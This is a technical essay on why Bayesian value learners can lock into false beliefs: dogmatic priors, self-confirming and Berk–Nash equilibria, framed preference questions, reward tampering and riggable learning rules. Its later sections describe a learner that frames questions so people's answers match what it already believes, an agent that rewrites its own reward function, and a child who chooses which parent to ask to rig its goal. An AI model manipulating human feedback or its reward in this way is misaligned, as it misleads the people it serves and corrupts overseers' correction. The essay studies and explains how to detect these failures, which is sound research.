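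3. Pick a small number ε above zero and form a new prior that gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ. Scaled so that they sum to one, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1, they are about 91% and 9%.
4. Let the agent follow π. Since ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and the agent's posterior for ν remains equal to its prior.

Following π has the same value under ν and ξ. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. This gives Leike and Hutter's theorem that whenever the agent has followed π so far and π's expected future reward under ξ is above ε, π's next action is the only optimal one. They call this a dogmatic prior because the threat of punishment keeps the agent to an arbitrary doctrine.

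The condition on expected reward is weak. With ε = 0.01, the agent stays with any policy that it expects to earn more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any arm whose expected reward is above zero. In a bit-prediction task, such a prior can keep the agent on a policy that gets every third bit right, although random guessing would do better. The agent's forecasts don't reveal the problem, because on the path it follows they match those of an agent with the ordinary prior.

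One exception is an agent that looks only one step ahead, which succeeds at sequence prediction because threats about later rewards don't affect it. Bayesian agents also do well in ergodic Markov decision processes, roughly environments where no mistake is permanent, as long as their planning horizon grows without limit. Otherwise the result extends well beyond AIXI. Leike and Hutter state that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to the agent is vulnerable if the designer can reweight the prior freely.

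A designer probably wouldn't choose such a prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the choices behind it unnatural. But they also report that attempts to define a natural universal prior have failed, so no agreed standard excludes the bad ones. In practice, it matters how closely a real learner's pessimistic hypotheses match the predictions of competing hypotheses. The two-task assistant at 30% has a mild form of the same problem, because both of its hypotheses predict the same results from A and the one it favours predicts a poor result from B.

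The theorem is about rewards that the agent observes, so applying it to human values is an inference. Suppose an assistant gives 91% probability to the hypothesis that a person would withdraw all trust if it ever raised the subject of money, and that this hypothesis otherwise predicts the same conversations and ratings as its rivals. As long as things are going tolerably well, the assistant will avoid the subject, and years of contented feedback will leave that probability at 91%. The person could correct it by bringing up money unprompted, but only if the hypothesis made that less likely than its rivals did. Most hypotheses about people differ in what they predict people will volunteer, so real value learners probably have more ways to correct a wrong prior than the theorem's agent does.

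*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory behind AIXI to embedded Bayesian agents, which regard themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as their observations. The usual merging result holds for such an agent if its prior includes the true universe, with the agent in it. When several such agents interact, their behaviour converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. This equilibrium allows an agent to hold false beliefs about actions it never takes, so dogmatic beliefs should be able to survive here too.

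Self-prediction may even strengthen them, although this is again an inference. An embedded agent's own actions are evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose one universe gives the agent's usual action a probability of 0.99 and punishes any other action, while a second gives the usual action a probability of 0.5 and punishes nothing. Each time the agent takes its usual action, the odds on the punishing universe almost double. A single deviation would divide the odds by 50, but six repetitions of the usual action outweigh that. The agent would become ever more confident of a punishment it has never tested, unless it also gave reasonable weight to a universe that makes the usual action just as likely but punishes nothing.

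### Self-confirming equilibrium

These learners settle into what game theory calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the policy is the best one given the learner's belief, and the belief correctly predicts everything the learner observes while following that policy. The belief may still be wrong about what would happen under other policies.

In the two-task example, assume again that the assistant cares only about immediate reward. If the person approves of B with probability 0.8, there are two kinds of self-confirming equilibrium:

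- The assistant always does A and gives 0.8 a probability of at most 40%.
- The assistant always does B and is certain of 0.8.

The assistant can't tell the first kind from a correct rejection of B using only its own data. If the true probability is 0.3, only the first kind exists, because an assistant that did B would discover its mistake. The seller who charges 1 and assigns probability 2/3 to the second demand model is also in a self-confirming equilibrium.

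A self-confirming prior leads the learner to act in ways that produce either no evidence against the prior or evidence that supports it whether or not it is true. The 30% prior is self-confirming because it keeps the impatient assistant with A from the first day. The 50% prior is not, but a little bad luck can still lead to the same kind of equilibrium. Anyone judging a learner needs to check for both problems.

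*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium for players whose model of the world may be mistaken. If the model is correct, meaning the prior includes the truth, and only one hypothesis fits the observed data, this is a Nash equilibrium, in which the players are right about each other's strategies and each responds as well as they can. If the model is correct but several hypotheses fit the data, it is a self-confirming equilibrium. Lock-in is therefore possible even with a correct model and flawless updating, as long as finding out would mean giving up some reward. With a mistaken model, Esponda and Pouzo note, beliefs can stay wrong even if the learner never stops experimenting.

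### When preference queries find the truth

Lock-in is easier to avoid when asking is separate from acting. In the two-task example, the only way to learn about B is to do it, and doing it may reduce reward. A system that shows people two options and asks which they prefer gives up about the same amount for every question and gains nothing from a particular answer. There are positive results for such systems.

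Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, prove one for comparative judgement, in which teachers look at two pieces of student work and say which is better. In the Bradley–Terry model, each item i has an unknown score θᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

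Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Only differences between scores matter, so the model fixes their sum at zero. The learner starts with a normal prior on the scores and may choose each pair in light of all earlier answers. Write kᵢⱼ(K) for the number of times that it has asked about the pair i, j in its first K questions. The main condition is that, for some fixed number p_min and every pair,

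lim inf kᵢⱼ(K)/K ≥ p_min > 0 as K → ∞

If every pair keeps a positive share of the questions in the long run, and the judges answer as the model assumes, the posterior converges to the true scores. If, in addition, no two true scores are equal, the learner's probability for the correct ranking converges to one.

The shares matter in the proof because any wrong set of scores predicts the wrong probability for at least one pair. Each question about that pair lowers, on average, the log-likelihood of the wrong scores relative to the true ones. If a positive share of the questions are about that pair, this gap grows in proportion to K, so the posterior weight on the wrong scores shrinks exponentially, even if the prior favored them. If the average information per question also converges, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem holds here too, and the posterior's spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

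Jayasinghe and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient, but it is probably stronger than necessary. If the model is right, repeated comparisons of A with B and of B with C also fix the difference between A and C, so a connected chain of comparisons should be enough. Du and colleagues' earlier result on bandits also required only that the number of tries grow without bound. However, asking about every pair can reveal when people's preferences don't fit on a single scale, which a chain of comparisons can't do.

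Anyone applying the theorem to a particular system has two things to check. The first is whether the system's own way of choosing questions meets the condition. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose three rules for picking the pair whose answer is expected to improve the ranking most, each using a different measure of improvement. They do not prove that a learner using these rules would keep asking about every pair, and instead add random questions at a fixed rate. An example in the paper gives reason to doubt that the rules would be enough alone. Of five items, A and B are clearly the best two, C seems better than D, and E has lost to both A and B. Nobody has compared C with E, but the rules are designed to pass over that pair in favour of A and B, because the other results already suggest that C would win. This is efficient, but it means that the learner asks least about the pairs whose answers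 it already expects to know.

The learner must also ask enough questions for the long-run result to apply. With 25 items there are 300 pairs. The usual limit in this field is ten comparisons per item, or 250 in total, so the learner cannot ask about every pair even once. Its ranking may still be good. In simulations with moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses made little difference to the ranking. But the learner's conclusions about some pairs will rest on the model and the prior, and the theorem does not guarantee that those conclusions are correct.

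### How the failure shows

When a learner has locked itself in, its logs show counts of informative questions that have stopped growing and posteriors on unasked questions that still equal the prior. The table shows what three impatient assistants would record if the person approves of B with probability 0.8.

| Assistant | Times it did B by day 10 | Times it did B by day 1,000 | Probability for 0.8 at the start | Probability for 0.8 on day 1,000 |
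|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 30% | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Starts at 50%, first answer is disapproval | 1 | 1 | 50% | 22% |
| Starts at 50%, never gives up on B | 10 | 1,000 | 50% | above 99.9% |

A learner whose count has stalled may still be right. If the true probability were 0.3, the second assistant's log could look the same, and the assistant would be right to avoid B. Whether its conclusion is well founded depends on how much evidence it had when it stopped trying B. One way to measure this is to repeat the update on the recorded answers, starting from different priors. After a single disapproval, a prior of 30% becomes 11% and a prior of 70% becomes 40%, so the conclusion still depends largely on the prior. After 20 tries with only 6 approvals, both priors would fall below 0.01%, and the assistant would have good grounds for abandoning B.

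Comparing posteriors with priors also needs care, because answers to related questions can shift beliefs about a question the learner never asked. A Bradley–Terry learner that has never compared C with E will still update its estimates of them as it compares each with other items. Comparing posteriors with priors is most informative for quantities that no answer has affected, such as the difference between the two weights in the fraud example.

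The seller who charges 1 gets more answers every day but learns nothing from them, because both hypotheses predict each answer with the same probability. The gap between those probabilities is therefore a better measure than the number of questions. Harrison and colleagues call a policy discriminative if this gap always exceeds some fixed positive amount, and they prove that under such a policy the seller's belief converges to the truth exponentially fast. Logging the gap for every question shows when a learner is collecting answers that can't correct it.

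A designer can do some of this checking before the learner runs. For a small set of hypotheses, the designer can calculate the probability below which the learner will stop trying each option, such as the 40% threshold here. If priors of 30% and 45% seemed equally reasonable to the designer, an arbitrary choice between them decides whether the assistant ever tries B.

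## Checking whether the learner changes the answers people give

A learner can keep asking useful questions and still reach false conclusions if the way it asks affects the answers. It might name one option first, describe it more warmly, or ask when most people would agree to anything. The effect on the prior depends on whether the observation model accounts for this influence. If it does, the learner gets less evidence but remains appropriately uncertain. Otherwise, the learner can become certain of something false.

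### When the learner allows for its influence

Take again the person who values either A or B and answers neutral questions correctly 80% of the time. Suppose the learner can also frame a question towards A or towards B, and people then give the framed answer 80% of the time whatever they value. (The figure is an assumption for the example. In a real system, a judge would have to measure it.)

A learner with a correct observation model assigns framed answers a likelihood ratio of 1, as in the earlier example of changed answers. If it starts at 80% for A, it will still be at 80% after a thousand framed answers.

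*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the same behaviour in a "direct learner", which treats the person's reward function as an unknown fact and the person's data as evidence about it. A direct learner doesn't update on data from a source it knows is untrustworthy.

Under weaker pressure, answers still give some evidence. Suppose that when the learner frames a question towards A, 95% of people who value A answer "A", but so do 65% of those who value B. An "A" then multiplies the odds on A by only 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5. A "B" divides them by 0.35/0.05 = 7, more than the factor of 4 from a neutral question, because the person gave that answer against the pressure. Each framed question gives roughly a third to a half as much evidence as a neutral one, measured by the average change in the log odds. A learner with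 the right model will still find the truth, but it will need to ask more questions.

### When the learner reads framed answers as free ones

Now suppose the observation model leaves out framing, so the learner treats every answer as 80% reliable. Suppose also that the learner frames each question towards the hypothesis it currently favours, and picks the framing at random when its odds are even. An assistant could do this without anyone intending it, for example by listing first whatever it expects the person to want.

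Each answer still shifts the learner's odds by a factor of 4, so its odds on A move in steps through 1:1, 4:1, 16:1 and so on, or through 1:4, 1:16 and so on when it favours B. A learner that starts at 80% for A has odds of 4:1, one step above even. While its odds are above even, it frames its questions towards A, so each answer moves the odds up a step with probability 0.8 and down a step with probability 0.2.

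This is the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory. Let h be the probability that a learner one rung up ever falls back to even odds. It falls at once with probability 0.2. Otherwise it is two rungs up and has to fall one rung twice, which happens with probability h². So

h = 0.2 + 0.8h²

which has the solutions h = 1/4 and h = 1. The learner climbs more often than it slips, so the right solution is 1/4. From two rungs up, the probability of ever falling back is (1/4)², or 1/16.

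A learner that never falls back to 50% ends certain of A. One that does fall back is then equally likely to end certain of A or of B. A learner that starts at 80% has a 3/4 chance of never falling back, so it ends certain of A with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 87.5%. For a learner that starts at 94.1%, or odds of 16 to 1, the probability is 15/16 + 1/16 × 1/2, or 96.9%. These probabilities don't depend on what the person values.

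| Starting probability for A | Ends certain of A with framed questions | With neutral questions, if the person values A | With neutral questions, if the person values B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 94.1% | 96.9% | 100% | 0% |

The prior washes out completely when the questions are neutral, but when they are framed, it determines the odds of each outcome. If those odds are even, the first coin toss and a few early answers determine the outcome.

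As before, the expected posterior equals the prior only under the learner's own probabilities, which here are wrong about how people answer. A learner that is 80% confident in A calculates an 80% chance that it will end up certain of A. Someone who knew about the framing would calculate 87.5%.

Asking can even make the learner less accurate than not asking. Suppose the 80% prior is accurate, meaning that 80% of the people the learner deals with value A. If it asked nothing and always assumed A, it would be right for 80% of them. After asking its framed questions, it is right for 87.5% of those who value A but only 12.5% of those who value B, or 72.5% overall. It is also almost certain of its conclusions, including the wrong ones.

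Weaker framing can still do this, but only above a threshold. Suppose a learner leans towards A, and its framing gets people who value B to answer "A" at most half the time. Its confidence in A will eventually fall below even odds. Its framing then pushes people towards the true answer, and it ends certain of B. If they answer "A" more than half the time, the learner has some chance of ending certain of A. With the 65% figure from the weaker example, a learner that starts at 80% for A has about a 57% chance of ending certain of A even though the person values B. So a modest difference in the strength of framing can greatly change the learner's conclusions.

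### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Strictly speaking, the framed learner's hypotheses are all false, because under each of them framing has no effect. As R. H. Berk described in 1966, when every hypothesis is false and the data are independent, a Bayesian posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses come closest to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo extend this to learners whose actions affect their data. For these learners, which hypothesis comes closest depends on what they do.

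Closeness here is a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts. For a single learner without private signals it is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) · ln [ Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ]

where σ(x) is the share of the time that the learner takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of result y after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability that hypothesis θ gives it. The divergence is zero if θ predicts correctly for every action the learner takes, and positive otherwise. Actions that the learner never takes have no weight, so it places no limit on what the learner believes about them.

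In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, two conditions hold:

1. The learner's behaviour is the best one given its belief.
2. Its belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest divergence, given that behaviour.

Bayes' rule leads to this particular measure. With two hypotheses and a stable pattern of behaviour, the odds on θ₁ over θ₂ after t observations are approximately

prior odds × exp( t · [K(σ, θ₂) − K(σ, θ₁)] )

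so the prior enters only as a fixed factor, while the difference in fit grows with t. The prior's direct effect washes out here too. But in the framing example the prior also influences σ, and through σ it influences which hypothesis fits better.

If a share s of the learner's questions lean towards A, hypothesis A has a divergence of 0.83 × (1 − s) and hypothesis B has a divergence of 0.83 × s. The hypothesis that the framing favours more often therefore fits better. If the learner always frames towards A, it gets 80% "A" answers, as hypothesis A predicts, so the divergence is zero and the learner's forecasts are perfect. Hypothesis B fits just as well if the learner always frames towards B. Both patterns are stable, and either can arise with the same person.

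The hypothesis that fits best can still fit badly. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and average demand is 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that demand falls in a straight line, but allows only lines that start too low and fall too slowly to match both figures. In equilibrium the seller charges the low price 35 times out of 36 and the high price otherwise, and settles on a line that predicts demand of about 33.3 and 6.7. The seller keeps trying both prices forever, but both forecasts stay wrong because no allowed line fits the results. Unlike the framed learner, this seller would fail a simple check of forecasts against sales.

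Another of their examples reverses the framed learner's mistake. A teacher sees a student perform, praises or criticises, and sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, and the teacher's words have no effect. Students who did badly the first time therefore tend to do better the second time, and those who did well tend to do worse. The teacher's model leaves out this regression to the mean. A teacher who criticises every below-average performance and praises every above-average one would conclude that criticism raises the next performance by about 0.8 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by as much. Each round of feedback supports this false belief, and in equilibrium the teacher criticises too often. The less the teacher loses by criticising good work, the more often the teacher does it.

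### Whether beliefs settle

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework, which has finitely many actions and results, has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. Their proof assumes that learners maximise immediate reward and that the rewards are subject to small random disturbances. It extends to learners that plan ahead if all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions the learner takes.

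These theorems don't imply that behaviour will settle. A partial converse shows that behaviour can converge to a given equilibrium from some prior, but it assumes that the best-fitting hypotheses agree in this way and allows the learner to make mistakes that shrink over time.

The results also depend on whether any hypothesis gives a possible result zero probability. Suppose action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time. Under the first hypothesis, A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time. Under the second, each succeeds a quarter of the time. Suppose also that A is the best action under the first hypothesis and B under the second. A single success with A permanently rules out the first hypothesis, so the learner does B from then on, even though the first hypothesis has the correct success rate for B and the second doesn't. Esponda and Pouzo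 exclude such cases by requiring that any hypothesis that gives a possible result zero probability has close neighbours that don't. This is a reason to design a value learner so that none of its hypotheses gives a possible answer zero probability.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies convergence for a single learner and shows that beliefs track the frequency of past actions even when behaviour never settles. After enough time, nearly all of the posterior is on hypotheses that fit almost as well as possible, given how often the learner has taken each action so far. In the long run, these frequencies follow a kind of differential equation, which identifies the equilibria that attract nearby behaviour and those that repel it.

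In the framing example, always framing questions towards A and always framing them towards B are both attracting equilibria. An even mixture of the two framings is also an equilibrium, since both hypotheses then fit equally well, but it repels because one extra question framed in either direction moves the learner further that way. According to the theory, a learner ends up at a repelling equilibrium with probability zero, which agrees with the ladder calculation.

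A learner can also undermine its own beliefs. In an example from Esponda and colleagues, each of two actions tends to produce results that make the other look better, and the learner doesn't realise that its actions affect the results. It switches back and forth forever, taking each action half the time. A value learner would do something similar if it always framed questions against the hypothesis it favoured, perhaps because its designer wanted it to test its beliefs. On the same ladder, its probability for A would be between 20% and 80% about 84% of the time. It would never settle, whatever the person valued, so it would avoid false certainty but still not learn the person's values.

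With three actions, beliefs can cycle instead of converging. Esponda and colleagues give an example in which each action, repeated for long enough, makes the next one look best. The action frequencies move away from the only equilibrium and follow a cycle. Each round takes longer than the last because a longer history takes more new data to shift, so a log from the middle of a round could easily look like convergence. When the unknown is a single number, such cycles are impossible under mild conditions, and if there are finitely many equilibrium values, the belief converges to one of them, though that value can still be false.

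### Learners that distrust their own models

A learner in a Berk–Nash equilibrium does not allow for the possibility that all of its hypotheses are wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, studies players who allow for this. Each player has a set of models it can defend but treats them as approximations. For each model, the player considers how badly an action could turn out if reality departed from that model, with a penalty that makes larger departures count for less. It then combines these cautious estimates across its models.

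In the resulting equilibrium, each player makes its best response, by this cautious standard, to a set of conjectures that its feedback cannot falsify. This is stricter than Berk–Nash equilibrium in one respect, because the seller with the wrong demand line meets the Berk–Nash conditions even though enough sales figures would falsify the seller's forecasts.

Formenti's framework concerns large populations playing a game repeatedly, so applying it to one value learner is an inference. But the framed learner's belief in A seems to pass the test, because A-framed questions produce exactly the answers that the belief predicts. Distrust might make such a learner hedge its actions, but it could not work out from its own data which part of the model to distrust.

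Caution can keep false beliefs in place, because a cautious learner avoids actions whose results it can't predict. Formenti reports earlier work by Battigalli and colleagues on players who are averse to not knowing which of their models is right. When such players observe their own payoffs, greater aversion leaves at least as many self-confirming equilibria as before. Formenti finds that this result doesn't hold in general when players also distrust their models, but that it does hold under two further assumptions. More informative feedback more dependably shrinks the set of behaviours that can persist in equilibrium. For the framed learner, such feedback would include choices the person makes when the learner isn't involved.

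### When changing the answers pays

So far the learner has framed its questions out of habit. The problem is more serious when framing earns it more reward. Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function. They distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one, which the agent uses to score itself. The implemented function will come to match the intended one under certain conditions, which the user assumes hold. One such condition is that the agent leaves the feedback alone. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by making one of these conditions fail.

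By this definition, not all influence is tampering. Explaining a question clearly also changes the answers, but the user presumably wanted that. Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify tampering, because whether something counts as tampering depends on what the user assumed and on which part of the system counts as the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants only diamonds. The implemented reward function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, but the user corrects it if the agent visits the user's square. The agent can also use two other squares to change the reward for rocks and diamonds itself. An agent that maximises the reward it observes makes both rocks and diamonds worth +1 and then collects both.

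Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram to find out whether an agent could gain from such behaviour. The nodes are the agent's decisions, its rewards and the other relevant quantities. The arrows show causal influence and the information available at each decision. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point the same way) from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

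For a learner that scores itself by whatever reward function it has learned, the path to look for is

framing → answers → learned reward function → reward

Suppose half of all people value A and the learner starts at even odds. Providing A is worth 1 to someone who values A, providing B is worth 0.6 to someone who values B, and providing the wrong service is worth nothing. The learner asks many questions, becomes practically certain, and then provides the service it thinks the person values. Its observation model still omits the effect of framing, but its planner has found by trial and error which policy scores best.

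| Policy | Average score by the learned reward function | Average value to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutral questions | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always frame towards A | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Always framing towards A makes the learner certain of A in every case, so it provides the service that scores 1. It gains 0.2 by its own measure, while people lose 0.3 on average.

A directed path doesn't prove that such a gain exists. If both services were worth 1, the path would still be there, but both policies would score 1.0 and the learner would gain nothing from framing. Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't show that one exists. Even ruling one out depends on drawing the arrows correctly. A judge who forgets that framing affects answers will leave out the arrow between them and wrongly conclude that the learner has no incentive to influence the answers.

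Now suppose instead that the learner aims at what the person actually values and treats the answers purely as evidence. The answers then affect reward only through what the learner does next:

framing → answers → later action → service → reward

If the answers affect the reward only through the learner's own later actions, the learner's only possible reason to influence them is to make them more informative. If such a learner knew the effect of framing, it would expect 0.5 from framed questions and 0.8 from neutral ones, so it would ask neutral ones.

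This result holds only if the answers affect reward in no other way. For example, if a manager who set the learner's budget also saw the answers, the learner could gain by changing them, regardless of what it concluded about the person. The answers must also carry no information about how the world works apart from the person's values. Even the wish for informative answers can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get them.

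A learner that aims at the person's actual values but leaves framing out of its observation model calculates that framed and neutral questions are equally informative. It expects 0.8 from either, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other. In the usual set-up it also cannot correct the model from its own data, because it never observes the person's values or the true reward, so the designer has to supply the link between values and answers.

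Designers often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. Everitt and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with. A learner built on it will therefore misread such data, even if its objective is sound.

### Accident, ability and incentive

A learner may change people's answers by accident or because it gains from doing so, and each case requires different evidence.

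| | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental influence | The learner's behaviour changes answers, although it gains nothing by this | Answers vary with the learner's behaviour, but its score would be no better for it |
| Ability to influence | Some action open to the learner would change answers, whether or not it takes it | People's answers change when someone else takes that action in a test |
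| Incentive to influence | Changing answers would raise the reward that the learner maximises | A directed path exists, and scoring both policies shows a gain |

The learner that frames questions by habit changes people's answers even though it has no incentive to. Checking a diagram alone would miss this, because diagrams test for incentives. Conversely, a learner with an incentive but little ability may behave well for a long time, then start to tamper when it becomes more capable or gains a new way to reach people. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most reinforcement learning agents of the time couldn't tamper seriously, though they mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. A judgement that old is weak evidence about a current system. An incentive is worth removing before the learner is able to act on it, and some designs do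 this by cutting the path from answers to reward.

The learner can change people's answers without intending to. A training process that rewards higher scores can favour warmer descriptions of A even if no part of the system represents the effect of those descriptions on people's answers.

### How the failure shows

The clearest sign that the learner is changing people's answers is that the answers vary with framing. A judge can test for this by tossing a coin before each question to decide how to frame it. In the example, 50 questions framed towards A would get about 40 "A" answers, and 50 framed towards B would get about 10. If the answers reflected only what the person values, both figures would be about the same. Reliably detecting a smaller shift, of ten percentage points, takes about 400 answers under each framing, which usually means pooling answers from many people.

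The coin toss is necessary because the learner's ordinary log can't show whether framing changes the answers. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a farmer's sprinkler. Data from days when the sprinkler happened to be on also reflect the season, whereas turning it on deliberately reveals the sprinkler's own effect. Similarly, the learner frames questions towards A when it already believes A, and it may believe A because the person values A. Framing towards A would then coincide with more "A" answers even if it had no effect on them. In other cases, the learner is certain of A and has stopped framing questions any other way, so the log contains no other framings to compare.

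Tossing the coin separately for each question can miss effects that build up. If an earlier question changes how someone answers a later one, the learner will already have influenced the answers under both framings. Assigning each person to one framing throughout avoids this but requires more people. The test also covers only the kinds of influence it varies. A learner that passes when the judge changes the order of the options may still fail when the judge changes the timing or the tone.

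The other sign is that the learner grows more confident whatever its prior, but different priors lead it to different conclusions. To detect this, the judge has to run the learner afresh from each prior. Replaying one log from a different prior reveals when a learner has stopped asking too early, but it doesn't work here. Suppose a learner starts at 80% for A, asks 20 framed questions, and gets 16 "A" answers and 4 "B" answers. Its odds on A are now about 67 million to 1. If the judge replays those answers from a prior of 20%, the odds are still about 4 million to 1, so the prior seems to have washed out. But a learner that really started at 20% would have framed its questions towards B and would probably have become certain of B.

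| Check | Learner that stopped asking too early | Learner that misreads framed answers | Learner that gets free, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay its log from another prior | Conclusions may differ | Conclusions agree | Conclusions agree |
| Run it afresh from another prior | Conclusions may differ, often with doubt remaining | Conclusions often conflict, each with near certainty | Conclusions agree |
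| Compare its forecasts with the answers it gets | Accurate | Accurate once it is confident | Accurate |
| Frame the questions at random | Answers barely change | Answers follow the framing | Answers barely change |

Fresh runs need people the learner hasn't already questioned, or a simulation of them. A simulation helps only if framing can change the simulated people's answers. If the designer builds it from the learner's own observation model, framing won't affect their answers, and all the runs will agree.

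## Checking whether the learning rule can be steered

Even a learner that gets honest answers and reads them correctly may be able to steer its learning rule. Armstrong and colleagues give exact conditions for when it can.

### From histories to reward functions

In their setting, the learner takes n actions and receives an observation after each one. A complete history is h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, and a reward function R assigns a number to every complete history. The learning rule, written ρ, gives each reward function a probability once the run is over:

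P(R | h, ρ)

This definition is broad enough to cover Bayesian inference, taking a programmer's word, and even writing down a reward function and then adopting it. In *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), Armstrong considers reserving the word "learning" for better-behaved rules, but decides against it because people usually count asking a programmer as learning.

The learner also has a prior ξ over environments. The prior determines which answers the learner expects, and the rule determines what those answers imply about its reward function. Since the learner knows both, it can work out where each course of action is likely to lead. It picks the policy π with the highest value:

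V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The formula scores each history using the reward function that the learner holds at the end of it. The learner can therefore raise its score by doing well on a given reward function, or by ending up with one that is easy to do well on.

In the paper's running example, a child asks either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever that parent says. If the answer is "banker", the child gets the reward function R_B, which yields a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", the child gets R_D, which yields only 1, because the example assumes that becoming a banker is easier.

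### Uninfluenceable and unriggable rules

A rule is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the reward function, and the history only helps the learner find out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be some η that gives each reward function a probability in each environment μ, such that for every reward function and every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

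The last factor is the ordinary Bayesian posterior over environments. The learner's actions affect how much it learns about μ, but they don't affect η.

Unriggability is a weaker condition that concerns only averages. Write e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R for the average reward function that the rule gives after history h. The rule is unriggable if, from every partial history hₘ, the expected result

Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) · e(h)

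is the same for every policy π. If some policy changes it, the rule is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as akin to an incentive for feedback tampering.

Unriggability is the martingale property of Bayesian posteriors applied to the learning rule. Whatever the learner does next, its expected future conclusion equals its present one. Every uninfluenceable rule has this property, because substituting the first equation into the second gives Σ_μ P(μ | hₘ, ξ) · e_η(μ), which does not depend on the policy. Here e_η(μ) is the average reward function that η gives in environment μ.

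The post illustrates the difference with a coin that has landed out of sight. Suppose the learner's reward function depends on which side is up. If the learner looks, it has an equal chance of becoming certain of heads or of tails. If it doesn't look, it stays at 50%. Its average credence in heads is 50% either way, so looking can't push the conclusion towards heads. But if the learner can also turn the coin over, it can make that average 100% or 0%. It then controls the outcome, even though "start at 50% and update on how the coin lies" sounds like a prior with an update rule.

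### The same rule under three priors

Whether the child's rule meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| Child's prior | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The child's rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, each with even odds | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
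| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", there is nothing to find out, and the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

With independent parents, the child can't shift the average by choosing which parent to ask, because each parent is equally likely to say either career. But the rule is still influenceable. Suppose some η generated it, and consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this environment is still possible, and the rule makes the child certain of R_B, so η must give R_B probability one there. The same reasoning about the father's answer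 shows that η must also give R_D probability one there. R_B and R_D can't both have probability one, so no η generates the rule.

More generally, the child's rule is unriggable exactly when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and uninfluenceable only when both have probability zero. Suppose the child thinks there is an 80% chance that the parents agree, with each career equally likely in that case, a 15% chance that only the mother would say "banker", and a 5% chance that only the father would. The mother then has a 55% chance of saying "banker" and the father a 45% chance. Asking the mother is worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 5.95, and asking the father is worth 5.05. The child gains 0.9 by asking the mother, although neither parent knows anything about the child that the other doesn't.

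To decide whether a rule is riggable, a judge needs to know both its code and what the learner believes about how different sources would answer. The same instruction, "do what the parent says", is riggable under one prior but not under another.

### How ordinary rules become riggable

A rule can be unriggable but influenceable only by coincidence. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), Armstrong asks what happens if the child finds one parent's diary. Suppose the child starts with independent parents and the diary reveals that the father has an 80% chance of saying "banker". Asking him is now worth 8.2, against 5.5 for the mother, so the rule has become riggable. Strictly speaking, a rule isn't unriggable if the learner could find such a diary, because the definition must hold from every partial history.

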